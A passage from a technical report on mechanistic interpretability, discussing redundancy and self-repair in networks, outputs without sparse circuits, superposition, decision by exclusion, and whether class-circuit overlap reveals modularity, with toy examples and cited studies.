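The number of sufficient circuits also depends on how much error one allows. In the fruit fly simulation, an earlier study had reduced 4,604 neurons to a circuit of 148. This circuit consists of the neuron that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three neurons between them. Mahdavi and colleagues tested it on 32 new settings of the simulation, where it lost 0.017 of the rhythm score on average.

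Removing neuron 1167, one of the three middle neurons, raised the loss to 0.912. Replacing it with neuron 86 brought the loss back to 0.078. With a tolerance of 0.05, the published circuit was the only sufficient one of its size that the search found. With a tolerance of 0.10, the circuit with neuron 86 also qualified, as did another with 149 neurons. The search didn't cover every possible circuit, so there may be alternatives at the stricter tolerance too.

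Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2⅔ has the same effect in the toy network. Four c units are then enough for class C, so it changes from a 6-of-8 to a 4-of-8 output. The number of minimal circuits rises from 28 to 70, and two of them can be disjoint. Circuits for one class may therefore look more varied in a study that allows them to disagree with the model more often.

Nobody has made a comparable count in a large image classifier. Repeated searches for one class agree only partly, as in Żukowska and colleagues' runs, but the k-of-n rule gives a rough idea of how much redundancy would produce such disagreement. If each search picks k of n interchangeable nodes at random, the expected Jaccard similarity J is about k/(2n − k), so

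k/n = 2J / (1 + J)

Zhang's same-class similarity of 0.65 gives k/n = 0.79, so his circuits of about 11,000 nodes would come from a pool of about 14,000. This is only an illustration, since real nodes aren't all interchangeable and redundancy isn't the only source of disagreement. A better test would compare equally faithful circuits and check that each still works without the nodes found only in the other.

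### Self-repair in language models

Researchers became interested in redundancy in language models because some heads seemed to take over when others failed. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found these backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for IOI sentences. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* described how later layers compensate for the removal of earlier ones, which researchers call self-repair.

Gong and colleagues measured how well the backups work. In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong one's. Removing the three heads that normally supply the name lowers this lead only to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as one would expect if the heads compensate for one another.

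To check that the backups do the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and held the backups at their normal outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57. Their conditional test also identified the known backups much better than measures taken from the intact model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.94 and the best of the other measures scored 0.67. When they instead removed three other heads, which caused similar damage, the test scored only 0.40, so the backups' response depends on which heads are missing.

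These backup heads change their output after an ablation, unlike the spare units in the toy network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that no part needs to switch on for this to happen. They attribute self-repair to counterweights, parts that constantly oppose a signal in proportion to its strength.

Suppose a head adds 2 to a score, a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the head adds, and the rest of the network adds 2. The score is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 1, to 2. The neuron provides no second circuit, although the rise in its contribution from −1 to 0 looks like compensation. If the output requires a score of 3, it still depends on the head.

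Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models. They identified one or two neurons that carried about half of each model's preference for the right answer, then varied the strength of that signal instead of simply deleting it. If λ is the strength, with 1 for the normal signal and 0 for none, their rule for the contribution of a later part r is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

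A counterweight has a negative γ. The rule predicts that a part's response follows a straight line, whereas the response of a part that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each part's range. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of ten heads followed the rule, all seven as counterweights.

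The rule doesn't exclude real backups. A head with a negative γ can make a positive contribution of its own, which grows when the main signal disappears, as in Gong and colleagues' backup heads. Such a head can help sustain the answer, unlike the neuron in the example above. A straight-line response therefore shows that a part was already connected to the signal, but whether it can replace the missing part still has to be tested.

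*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. In a second test, the researchers left the ten heads working but blocked their direct signal to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, as expected of counterweights. The backup heads hardly responded, so their compensation must depend on more than the loss of that direct signal.

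## Outputs with no sparse circuit

Redundancy can give an output several circuits without making any of them small, as in class C of the toy network. A search in a real classifier might return 15% of the nodes for most classes and 60% for one class at the same fidelity. Such a result has at least five possible explanations:

- The class needs all of those nodes.
- Its evidence is spread redundantly, so that any large enough subset of nodes works.
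- The computation is compact, but in directions that mix many units.
- The network chooses the class by ruling out the others.
- A smaller circuit exists, but the search, the tolerance or the type of ablation hid it.

When a search finds no sparse circuit for a class, the class may need every node, in which case nobody can edit it without changing most of the network. The search may also have failed, and then the result is not evidence about the network.

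### Keeping random units

An output that needs all of its 100 units and one that needs any 60 of them both have large circuits. Keeping random subsets of the units distinguishes the two, because the outputs survive at different rates. The table gives the chance that an output fed by 100 units survives when only a random subset is kept. The last column covers the possibility that a search missed a small circuit, using an output that depends on five particular units.

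| Units kept at random | Needs all 100 | Needs any 60 | Needs five particular units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 90 | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 0% | 100% | 7% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Units in a trained network contribute unequal amounts, so the steps would be less sharp. The variation between random draws also indicates how evenly the evidence is spread. Every draw of 70 units does about equally well if the evidence is spread evenly, whereas some draws work and most fail if the output depends on five particular units.

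In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took random neurons from the second-to-last layer of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a new final layer on them to classify a different set of images. With 20% of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons, accuracy on CIFAR-10 came within 5% of that of the whole layer and varied little across five random draws. When they made the layer narrower and retrained the network, the redundancy fell.

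The share of neurons needed to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy depended on the task. ResNet-50 needed 10% for CIFAR-10 and for a set of 37 pet breeds, 50% for CIFAR-100 and 80% for 102 kinds of flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more neurons. They also warn that discarding neurons can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes, so an average over classes could hide a class that needs most of the layer.

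Retraining the final layer on a random subset of units is an easier test than a circuit search. Suppose each of 100 units adds 0.05 to a score that must reach 3. With the original weights, reaching 3 takes 60 units. Retraining could triple the weights, and then 20 units would be enough. Retraining therefore measures how much information the subset holds, whereas a test of class circuits has to leave the final weights unchanged.

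### Compact in other directions

In the earlier example of fur and chrome, both classes needed both units, although each class depended on only one feature. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network in which the same thing happens on a much larger scale. The network receives 100 inputs, three of which are on at a time, and is trained to compute whether both inputs are on for each of the 4,950 possible pairs. Its first layer has 1,000 neurons, too few for each pair to have its own. A second layer computes each output as a weighted sum of their activations.

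In the trained network, each neuron's weights on the 100 inputs took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, depending on the weight they give each input. The table shows what a neuron in each group outputs if it adds a constant of 0.05, sets negative sums to zero and receives nothing from the third active input.

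| Inputs on | A: both weights positive | B1: only the first positive | B2: only the second positive | C: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can average the output of each group and compute 4 × (A − B1 − B2 + C), which is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Every neuron belongs to one of the four groups for every pair, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. A search for the circuit of one pair would find nearly the whole network.

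The third active input disturbs each neuron, but averaging over hundreds of neurons cancels most of the disturbance. Newgas estimates, with several approximations, that the variance of the remaining error scales as s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d the number of neurons. Keeping a random half of the neurons and rescaling the sums would therefore roughly double the variance. Accuracy would decline gradually, much as it does when the evidence is redundant, so testing random subsets isn't enough to distinguish redundancy from superposition.

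The scheme appears only when few inputs are on at once. From about 10 active inputs out of 100, training began to yield cruder solutions, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. In one such solution, each active input adds about 0.4 to the scores of all its pairs, so a pair with one active input gets half the score of a pair with two. The network spread its computation over all its neurons even when it had enough to give each pair its own, so the scheme doesn't require a shortage of neurons.

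Newgas attributes this partly to weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights. It penalizes one weight of 1 a hundred times as much as a hundred weights of 0.01 combined, although both add up to 1. The first layer may not need to learn anything special. When Newgas froze it at random values, the output layer still learned a similar pattern of weights.

#### Does training produce superposition?

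Toy networks differ in how readily training leads them to compute in superposition, which means computing more functions than they have neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a different network, which seemed to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The network's training targets accidentally mixed other inputs into each answer. When the researchers removed this mixture, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50.

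The sparsity of the inputs still affected how the network arranged its weights. Several neurons computed each function together when each input was active at most about 5% of the time. When each was active at least 20% of the time, the network gave about half of the functions a neuron each and mostly ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues trace the network's advantage to the flawed targets, though an observer who saw only the spread-out weights could have taken them for superposition.

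A follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), used the fourth power of each error in the loss instead of the square, which heavily penalizes ignoring a function completely. It argues that the resulting network does compute in superposition. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), each feature in that network uses only a few of the neurons. Superposition therefore does not always produce the dense circuits found in Newgas's network.

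#### Searching along other directions

The natural test is to repeat the search with different directions as the nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of the neurons inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the blocks' output values, at comparable fidelity. Someone who searched only the output values might have concluded that agreement has no small circuit.

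This test is too easy to pass if any direction can count as a node. The weights that link the second-to-last layer to a class's logit define a single direction. Keeping that direction and removing all others preserves the logit exactly, so every class has a "circuit" of one node in that layer. The directions should come from a dictionary learned without class labels, and the search should include earlier layers. Random directions would be a useful control.

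Redundant units can also form a single direction. The toy network's eight c units always switch on together, so a dictionary would probably describe them as one feature. Participation counts distinguish this redundancy from superposition, because the c units serve only class C, while each of Newgas's neurons serves every output.

### Decision by exclusion

A network may also output a class because there is no evidence for any other. Suppose a network has ten equally frequent classes and outputs the one with the highest score. Class Z has a fixed score of 0.5. Each of the other nine classes has one unit, which sets that class's score to 1 on images of the class and 0 on all other images.

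| Image | Score of Z | Highest other score | Decision | Decision with all nine units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class Z | 0.5 | 0 | Z | Z |
| any other class | 0.5 | 1 | the right class | Z |

On images of Z, the empty circuit is sufficient, since the classifier outputs Z with every unit ablated. On all images, the circuit needs all nine units to rule out Z when another class is correct. Without the unit for class P, for example, it labels P's images as Z. Z's circuit is thus the union of the other classes' circuits. If each of those had 100 units and they shared none, Z's circuit would have 900. Mean ablation gives the same result, because each unit's mean is 0.1, which is below 0.5.

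Tolerating some disagreement reduces the circuit's size somewhat. If half of the test images show Z and the other half are divided equally among the nine other classes, a circuit with m of the nine units has a κ of m/9, so a target of 0.7 would require seven units.

The methods used on image classifiers would give contradictory results for Z. Żukowska and colleagues search only with images of the class itself, so they would find an empty circuit. The AlexNet method would also produce an empty circuit, even when tested on all images, because the full network supplies the other classes' scores. With Zhang's method, Z would have one of the largest circuits in the network, because the circuit has to compute the score of the highest-scoring competing class and half of the training images show other classes.

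Classes recognised partly by exclusion are probably more common than classes with no evidence of their own. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly by its snout and feet and partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. A unit can encode a feature's absence if it has a negative weight on that feature's detector and another input that keeps it active when the feature is missing. Unit s in the extended toy network similarly prevented false alarms for class A.

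Methods that explain a decision by pointing to parts of the image usually miss evidence that comes from a feature's absence, because a photograph of a setter contains no spaniel snout to point to. Hesse and colleagues instead calculate what contributes to the setter score on photographs of other classes, where a spaniel's snout should lower it. They caution that negative contributions can also be noise. A similar test for circuits would search once with the class's own images and once with all images. A tiny circuit in the first search and a huge one in the second would indicate that the classifier identifies the class by exclusion.

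*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, which also studied networks trained on small pictures of clothing, contains possible cases. In one, a circuit of 26 channels recognised every ankle boot, but the network still recognised 85.8% of them without it. For bags, the circuit had 30 channels and accuracy without it was 81.3%. The paper attributes this to backup pathways. However, the tests used only images of the circuit's own class, so a network that defaults to "ankle boot" when other evidence is missing would produce the same figures.

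Counting how many sneakers and sandals the damaged network also classifies as ankle boots would distinguish the two explanations. In a second network with a different architecture, removing the ankle boot circuit left an accuracy of 0.2%, so the correct explanation can't be a property of ankle boots alone.

### When the search is at fault

A large circuit can be attributed to the network only after ruling out the search method as the cause, because better searches have found much smaller circuits. The certified circuits of Anani and colleagues reached their best accuracy at about half the density of ordinary ones, and changing only the size penalty made Zhang's circuits considerably smaller.

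A strict tolerance can make a concentrated computation look spread out. Suppose one output gets half its score from its strongest unit, a quarter from the next, an eighth from the third and so on, while another gets equal amounts from each of 100 units.

| Share of the score to preserve | Units needed, halving contributions | Units needed, equal contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 90 |
| 99% | 7 | 99 |
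| 99.9% | 10 | 100 |

When the search must keep the score within 0.1% instead of 10%, the concentrated output's circuit is two and a half times as large, and most of the added units have little effect on the score. Seeing this requires measuring circuit size at more than one tolerance.

The choice of images can also make a circuit larger. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises standard searches for averaging their scores over all examples of a task, as if the model handled every example in the same way. Suppose a network recognises ten different views of an alligator with ten separate groups of five units. Each photograph needs only five units, but a circuit for the whole class needs 50. Searching separately within groups of similar photographs would find the small circuits.

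Circuit size also depends on which parts researchers include. Sheng and Fu extracted three graphs from the same models: a compact circuit of attention outputs and MLP neurons, a wider graph that adds the parts that read, route and write information, and one pruned until the loss reached a set limit. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether a task has a small circuit even if they agree about how the network works.

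A stronger check is to run the search on a network whose small circuit is already known, such as one from the Tracr or InterpBench benchmarks. If the search returns a large circuit there, the large circuits it finds elsewhere are weak evidence that no small circuit exists. Another strong check is to prove a lower bound on circuit size with blocking sets, as Hadad and colleagues did, though so far this works only in small networks. If the bound is close to the size of the circuit found, the search did not miss a much smaller one for that tolerance and type of ablation.

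### Reports of large or spread-out circuits

There is little direct evidence on classes that lack small circuits. The federated networks provide one of the few published lists of circuit sizes by class. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the circuits ranged from 23 channels for dogs to 88 for cats, out of 1,344. The cat circuit was almost four times the size of the dog circuit but still held only 6.5% of the channels.

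The differences in circuit size may reflect the network's errors more than its organisation. The four classes with the largest circuits (cats, deer, airplanes and horses) were the four that the network recognised worst, with accuracies between 0% and 10.8%. All ten circuits labelled at least 97.5% of their own class's images correctly, so the cat circuit had to reverse the network's decision on nearly every cat image. The search may have needed more channels to do this. In a simpler network trained on the same kind of data, circuit size and accuracy showed no such pattern, and the cat circuit was smaller than those for trucks and automobiles.

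In Zhang's transformer, circuit size reflects more than noise from the search. Zhang measured how much each class's circuit changed in size when he pruned the model. Two searches with the images in different orders gave similar changes, with a reliability of 0.89, though he checked only six classes. The sizes could still be repeatable because the search fails in the same way every time.

#### Arithmetic in Gemma-9B

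Arithmetic is often said to be spread across many parts of a language model. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) compared three yes-or-no tasks in Gemma-9B: judging grammar, checking word problems, and checking sums such as 1338 + 88 = 1426. For each task, they removed the attention heads in the most important quarter of the layers. They measured the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on at most five directions of the model's final layer, rather than the accuracy of the model's own answers.

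| Task | Accuracy with all heads | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy required of the restored heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sums | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

They then searched the removed heads for a set in which restoring any ten would recover at least a quarter of the lost accuracy. The last column follows from that rule. Over 20 runs, the heads selected for the sum-checking task were spread more evenly across the model than those selected for the other tasks.

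Arithmetic may still have a small circuit. The search looks for heads that can replace one another in groups of ten, so a wide spread suggests that many small groups each help enough. Chowdhary and colleagues suspect that each task has several equivalent circuits. Ten heads are also not a circuit on their own, since the other three quarters of the layers stay intact. The required accuracy for sums is only 0.66, when guessing gives 0.5, and the wrong sums were off by half, so a rough estimate is enough to reject them.

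The paper doesn't report how many heads the sets contained or compare them with random heads. Its written definition, the smallest set from which any ten heads restore performance, is also too loose. Any ten heads would qualify, because restoring all ten gives back the complete model. The search avoids this by keeping the whole group of important layers ablated and discarding groups of heads that fail.

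Studies that used other nodes found more compact structure. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the highest-ranked neurons formed a small core shared by symbolic sums, code and word problems, while lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the different digits of an answer. The groups were fairly large, but under strict selection they overlapped by less than 2%. *Causal Head Gating* reports several sparse sets of attention heads in Llama 3 models that are each sufficient for a task, and its tasks include mathematical reasoning. These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't refute the result for Gemma-9B, but they make it doubtful that arithmetic in general lacks small circuits.

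### Telling the explanations apart

No published study appears to have distinguished between the five explanations for a class in a real image classifier. Checking the search first would make sense, since the other tests compare circuits that the search has to find. More than one explanation can apply to the same class. For example, a network might recognise a spaniel both from redundant evidence and from the absence of a setter's features.

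| Explanation | Signature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Every node is needed | Accuracy collapses when any node of the circuit is missing | Remove nodes singly, then keep random fractions |
| Evidence is spread redundantly | Random subsets of the same size do equally well, down to some minimum size, and the nodes serve few other classes | Keep random fractions without retraining the final layer, and check participation counts |
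| The computation is compact in other directions | The circuit is large in units but small in dictionary features, and its units serve many classes | Repeat the search with features learned without labels, and with random directions as a control |
| The network decides by exclusion | The circuit is tiny on the class's own images and huge on all images | Search with both sets of images, and count how many images of other classes the ablated network assigns to the class |
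| The search, tolerance or ablation failed | Circuit size changes greatly with the settings | Vary the settings, try the search on a network with a known circuit, and prove a lower bound where possible |

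## What circuit overlap says about modularity

Researchers use "modular" for two different properties of a network. A network is structurally modular if its units fall into groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. It is functionally modular if it uses different parts for different functions. Class circuits are evidence about functional modularity, with the recognition of each class as one function. If the alligator and revolver circuits are small and share few nodes, that would be some evidence that the network is functionally modular.

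A network can be modular in structure without being modular in function, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a network could have two halves that don't connect before the final scores, each containing some of the units that every class needs. Its structure would be perfectly modular, but removing either half would harm every class. In another network, an alligator unit might be connected to a revolver unit by two strong paths whose effects cancel out. The weights would look tangled, although neither class would affect the other.

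### Measuring structure

Filan, Hod and colleagues measured structural modularity in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), and Filan, Casper and colleagues extended the work in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). Both papers treat a network as a graph whose edges are its weights. Spectral clustering, a standard algorithm for dividing graphs, then looks for groups with a low cut:

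cut = Σ_g (weight of the edges that leave group g) / (weight of all edges attached to group g)

If four groups each have 20% of their edge weight on connections to other groups, the cut is 0.8. For four equal groups chosen at random, the share would be about 75% and the cut about 3.

A graph with few edges is easier to divide whatever its organisation, so a low cut alone does not show that a network is modular. The researchers therefore shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, cluster the shuffled copies and compare the cuts. In 2020, pruned networks often had a lower cut than all 320 of their shuffled copies. But 5 of the 10 networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a higher cut than all of their shuffled copies, and even the more clusterable networks were far from cleanly divided. The 2021 results were more consistent for large ImageNet networks, which were reliably more clusterable than 99 of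 100 shuffled copies.

### Measuring function

To study functional modularity, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) learned a separate mask over a network's weights for each subtask. If two subtasks need different weights, their masks differ. Zhang cites this work and applies the same idea to class circuits, with nodes in place of weights and classes in place of subtasks.

Another approach groups units by how similarly they behave. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, compute the similarity of every pair of units and look for the grouping with the highest score on a measure from network science:

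Q = Σ (A_ij − a_i a_j), summed over pairs of units in the same group

Here A_ij is the similarity of units i and j as a share of all similarity in the network, and a_i is unit i's total share. The subtracted term is the similarity expected by chance. Subtracting it gives a score of 0 to the grouping that puts every unit into a single group, which would otherwise always score highest.

Two units can be similar because they respond to the same inputs or because they affect the same outputs. Lange and colleagues found that measures of input similarity usually agreed with each other on how to group units, as did measures of output similarity, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. The suppressing unit s in the extended toy network shows how this can happen. It responds to B and C images, like the units of those classes, but affects only A's score. Class circuits depend on units' effects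 on outputs, so groups based on responses to inputs are a poor guide to them.

### From disjoint circuits to modules

Suppose that a study finds circuits for alligators and revolvers with no nodes in common. The argument that the network has a module for each class runs as follows:

1. The circuits are the parts that the model uses to recognise the two classes.
2. They stay separate under other types of ablation, with other kinds of node and in repeated searches.
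3. The parts in one circuit do not influence the parts in the other.
4. The network therefore has a separate module for each class.

#### Does the model use these circuits?

Zhang found masks for a false rule, which showed that a search may put together nodes that do something the model never does. So when a search finds two disjoint circuits, the lack of overlap may be due more to the search than to the network.

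Zhang's restoration test is good evidence against this worry. The alligator repair described at the start of the report was one of 100 such experiments, one per class. Each restored only deleted weights that connected two nodes in the class's circuit. Across all classes, this reversed 93% of the total drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes reversed at most 42%. With a second pruning method, which deletes the smallest weights, restoring weights in a class's own circuit reversed 81%.

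The circuit keeps its advantage when the comparison weights are similar in size and come from the same layers. Zhang matched them using each weight's layer and pruning score, and the circuit reversed 94% of the damage while the comparison weights reversed 8%. Zhang also tested five scores designed to find weights that matter for a class. The weights chosen by the best score reversed 65%, compared with 95% for the circuit at the same number of weights.

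These circuits therefore contain much of what their classes depend on, but possibly not all of it, since a class could have another sufficient circuit elsewhere in the network. The test also provides little evidence about circuits found by other methods, particularly those trained on correct labels.

#### Does the separation persist?

The overlap between two circuits can change with almost every choice made in searching for them, including the type of ablation and the size of the nodes. One could conclude from this that there is no fact about whether they are separate.

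But some of these changes reflect a change in the question. For instance, two tasks can share an MLP block without sharing any of its neurons. A claim about modularity therefore has to specify which kind of part it is about, and whether a constant signal such as that of unit g counts as part of a decision. Different answers for different kinds of part then don't contradict each other.

Disagreement between repeated searches is more serious because the question is the same each time. If a search for alligators picks b1 and a search for revolvers picks b2, the circuits may look separate even though either class could have used either unit. A stricter test would pool the nodes from many searches for each class. If no node from any alligator search appeared in any revolver search, the choice among interchangeable nodes would be unlikely to explain the separation.

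#### Do the parts influence each other?

Disjoint circuits can still interact. Suppose unit p raises the score of class P, unit q raises the score of class Q, and q also has a negative connection to p. When a photograph shows only one of the classes, only that class's unit is on, so p alone is a sufficient circuit for P and q alone is one for Q. When a photograph shows both, q switches p off and the network outputs Q, but it would output P if q were removed.

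The search misses this connection because it holds q at a fixed value while testing p. Zero-ablating q on ordinary photographs of P would also miss it, because q is already off on them. To find it, one would have to ablate q on photographs that contain both objects, or measure the weights between the two circuits.

Requiring no influence at all would be too strict, because the modules of an engineered system also exchange signals. A large specificity gap on ordinary and mixed photographs would show that the influence is weak.

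#### Do separate circuits amount to modules?

Even if all of this holds for alligators and revolvers, the network may not have a module for each class. The circuits for alligators and crocodiles might be nearly identical, in which case the network has a module for large reptiles. Showing that each class has its own module requires comparing similar classes as well as dissimilar ones.

Overlap is also weak evidence against modularity. A network could have separate groups of units for edges, fur and metal, each working independently. The circuits of two furry animals would then overlap heavily because both would contain the edge and fur groups, even though the network is highly modular. Comparing class circuits shows whether a network is modular by class, but it can miss a division by feature. The core shared by nearly all classes in DeiT-III could be one module, several modules or none. One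 sign of a module would be a group of units that always appear together, so that any class circuit containing one of them contains the others.

### Redundancy and modularity

Finding several circuits for one class doesn't show whether the class has its own module. Two copies of a detector can each be a module, as b1 and b2 would be if each had its own connections to the image. A pool of interchangeable units can belong to one class, like the eight c units, or to many.

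The table compares three hypothetical arrangements of units for classes C and D, on the assumption that each search picks at random among equally good units. In the third, each class needs one unit of its own and any six of eight shared units.

| Arrangement | Average Jaccard similarity of two circuits for C | Average Jaccard similarity of a circuit for C and one for D |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies for each class, either one sufficient | 0.50 | 0 |
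| Eight units for each class, any six sufficient | 0.61 | 0 |
| Eight shared units, any six sufficient with the class's own unit | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Repeated searches for C give almost the same result in the last two rows, but only the pool in the middle row belongs to one class. Ablating the whole pool in the last row would break both classes. Disagreement between searches for one class is therefore evidence of redundancy, but testing for modularity requires comparing classes.

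### Pruning changes the weights but not the circuits

If structural modularity produced functional modularity, making a network's weights more modular should make its class circuits smaller or more separate. Zhang tested this by pruning DeiT-III and then briefly retraining it to recover accuracy. The main pruning method, Wanda, deletes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input.

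Zhang measures structure with the modularity gap, computed for the MLP blocks as the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the cut of the real network. A larger gap means a more modular network.

| Model | Modularity gap | Average circuit, share of nodes | Shared core divided by circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned | 0.27 | 15.0% | 0.177 |
| 70% of weights deleted | 0.54 | 15.8% | 0.184 |
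| 90% of weights deleted | 1.03 | 15.8% | 0.197 |

The gap doubled and then nearly doubled again, while the circuits grew slightly and their overlap did not decrease. Circuits of related classes still overlapped slightly more than those of unrelated classes, by about the same margin as before.

Most of the increase in the gap at 70% comes from the positions of the deleted weights. Ordinary shuffling moves the zeros as well as the surviving weights. When Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap was 0.33. Pruning had therefore cut many of the connections between groups, but the remaining weights were only a little better organised than before.

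Retraining alone could have enlarged the circuits, so Zhang also retrained an unpruned copy. Its circuits grew by 0.24 percentage points, and those of the model pruned to 70% were another 0.58 points larger. Pruned models may also have larger circuits because they are more fragile. When a random 10% of nodes were set to their mean values, the unpruned model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models pruned to 70% kept about half, and those pruned to 90% kept almost none. A fragile model may need more of its nodes intact to reach the same decision.

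Fragility is probably only part of the explanation. Deleting the smallest weights made the model about as fragile as Wanda did at 70% but enlarged its circuits more than twice as much. When Zhang used resampling on 20 classes, one model pruned to 70% still had larger circuits than the unpruned model, but a model pruned to 90% no longer clearly did.

The experiment is strong evidence that a modular weight graph doesn't imply small or separate class circuits. The gap describes each MLP block separately, whereas a class circuit runs through the whole network. A block could also divide neatly into groups of units that every class uses. The experiment doesn't settle whether the groups in the weight graph do anything distinctive.

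#### Which classes lose most

Pruning to 90% lowered the average class's accuracy by about 20 percentage points compared with the retrained unpruned model. Classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of 0.39 for Wanda and 0.42 for deleting the smallest weights.

The association appeared whether or not pruning removed a greater share of the weights from larger circuits. Wanda did remove a greater share from them, but deleting the smallest weights removed about the same share from every circuit. The association also remained after Zhang controlled for six other factors, including the class's accuracy before pruning and the number of training images.

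Losing some weights tended to harm classes with large circuits more. This fits better with the circuits being large because their classes need many nodes at once than with their being mostly redundant pools, like the eight c units, which should make the loss easier to tolerate. The correlations are moderate, though, and redundant classes could still be common among the exceptions.

### Training for separate clusters

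Pruning acts on a network that has already learned how to recognise its classes. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, encouraged separation during training instead. They divided the inputs and outputs of a layer into k clusters and measured its clusterability:

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

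When a network with no organisation is split into k equal clusters, its clusterability C is about 1/k. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best clustering found for k = 2 had a C of about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Adding a reward for high clusterability to the training loss can raise C almost to 1. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, two passes of such training raised C from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters.

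Golechha and colleagues then removed connections one at a time to find a circuit for each CIFAR-10 class. The ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than those of the network with four trained clusters, and the results on MNIST were similar. There are too few missing connections between clusters to account directly for this difference. Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 among 271,424 parameters. The layer sizes they list suggest about 3,000 for each clustered layer, but even that is only around 1% of the network. The training must have changed how the rest of the network works, unless the circuits found in one network lost more fidelity than those found in the other. That is possible because the comparison, unlike Zhang's, does not match fidelity.

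Clusters were not more specialized when circuits were smaller. Golechha and colleagues tested specialization on CIFAR-10 by switching on one cluster at a time, with the others set to zero, and then switching off one at a time. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, and another recognised ships nearly as well on its own. The first looks like a module for trucks, but the reward for clusterability didn't cause this specialization, because groups of units in an ordinary network specialized by class to about the same extent.

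One likely reason is that the clusters are only one layer deep. Golechha and colleagues apply the reward to single weight matrices and note that deeper modules would require matching clusters from layer to layer. In their image network, most of the parameters are in an earlier layer that feeds all four clusters, so every cluster can receive information about every class.

Results for language models were no more encouraging. A version of Gemma trained on chemistry questions hardly specialized by question type, with or without the reward, and it performed worse with the reward. For GPT-2, the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same chart, so the chart can't support either conclusion.

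Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found a similar limit in small networks with built-in modules. Only extreme structural modularity guaranteed that the modules would specialize.

### Training with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues trained language models with most weights at zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models that predicted text equally well. This effect was much larger than that of pruning or clusterability training, and it suggests that a network can learn a more compact computation if it has few connections from the start.

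A replication on three other language tasks also found that sparse models tended to have smaller circuits, but it raised doubts about whether the circuits are faithful to the model. It measured circuit size in nodes, so the smaller circuits weren't just a result of sparse models having fewer edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits at equal loss on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and a simplified version of the IOI task. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models did.

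The replication then trained masks on a nonsense rule, under which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes followed this rule more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10, but the result shows that the search can build a small circuit for something the model doesn't do.

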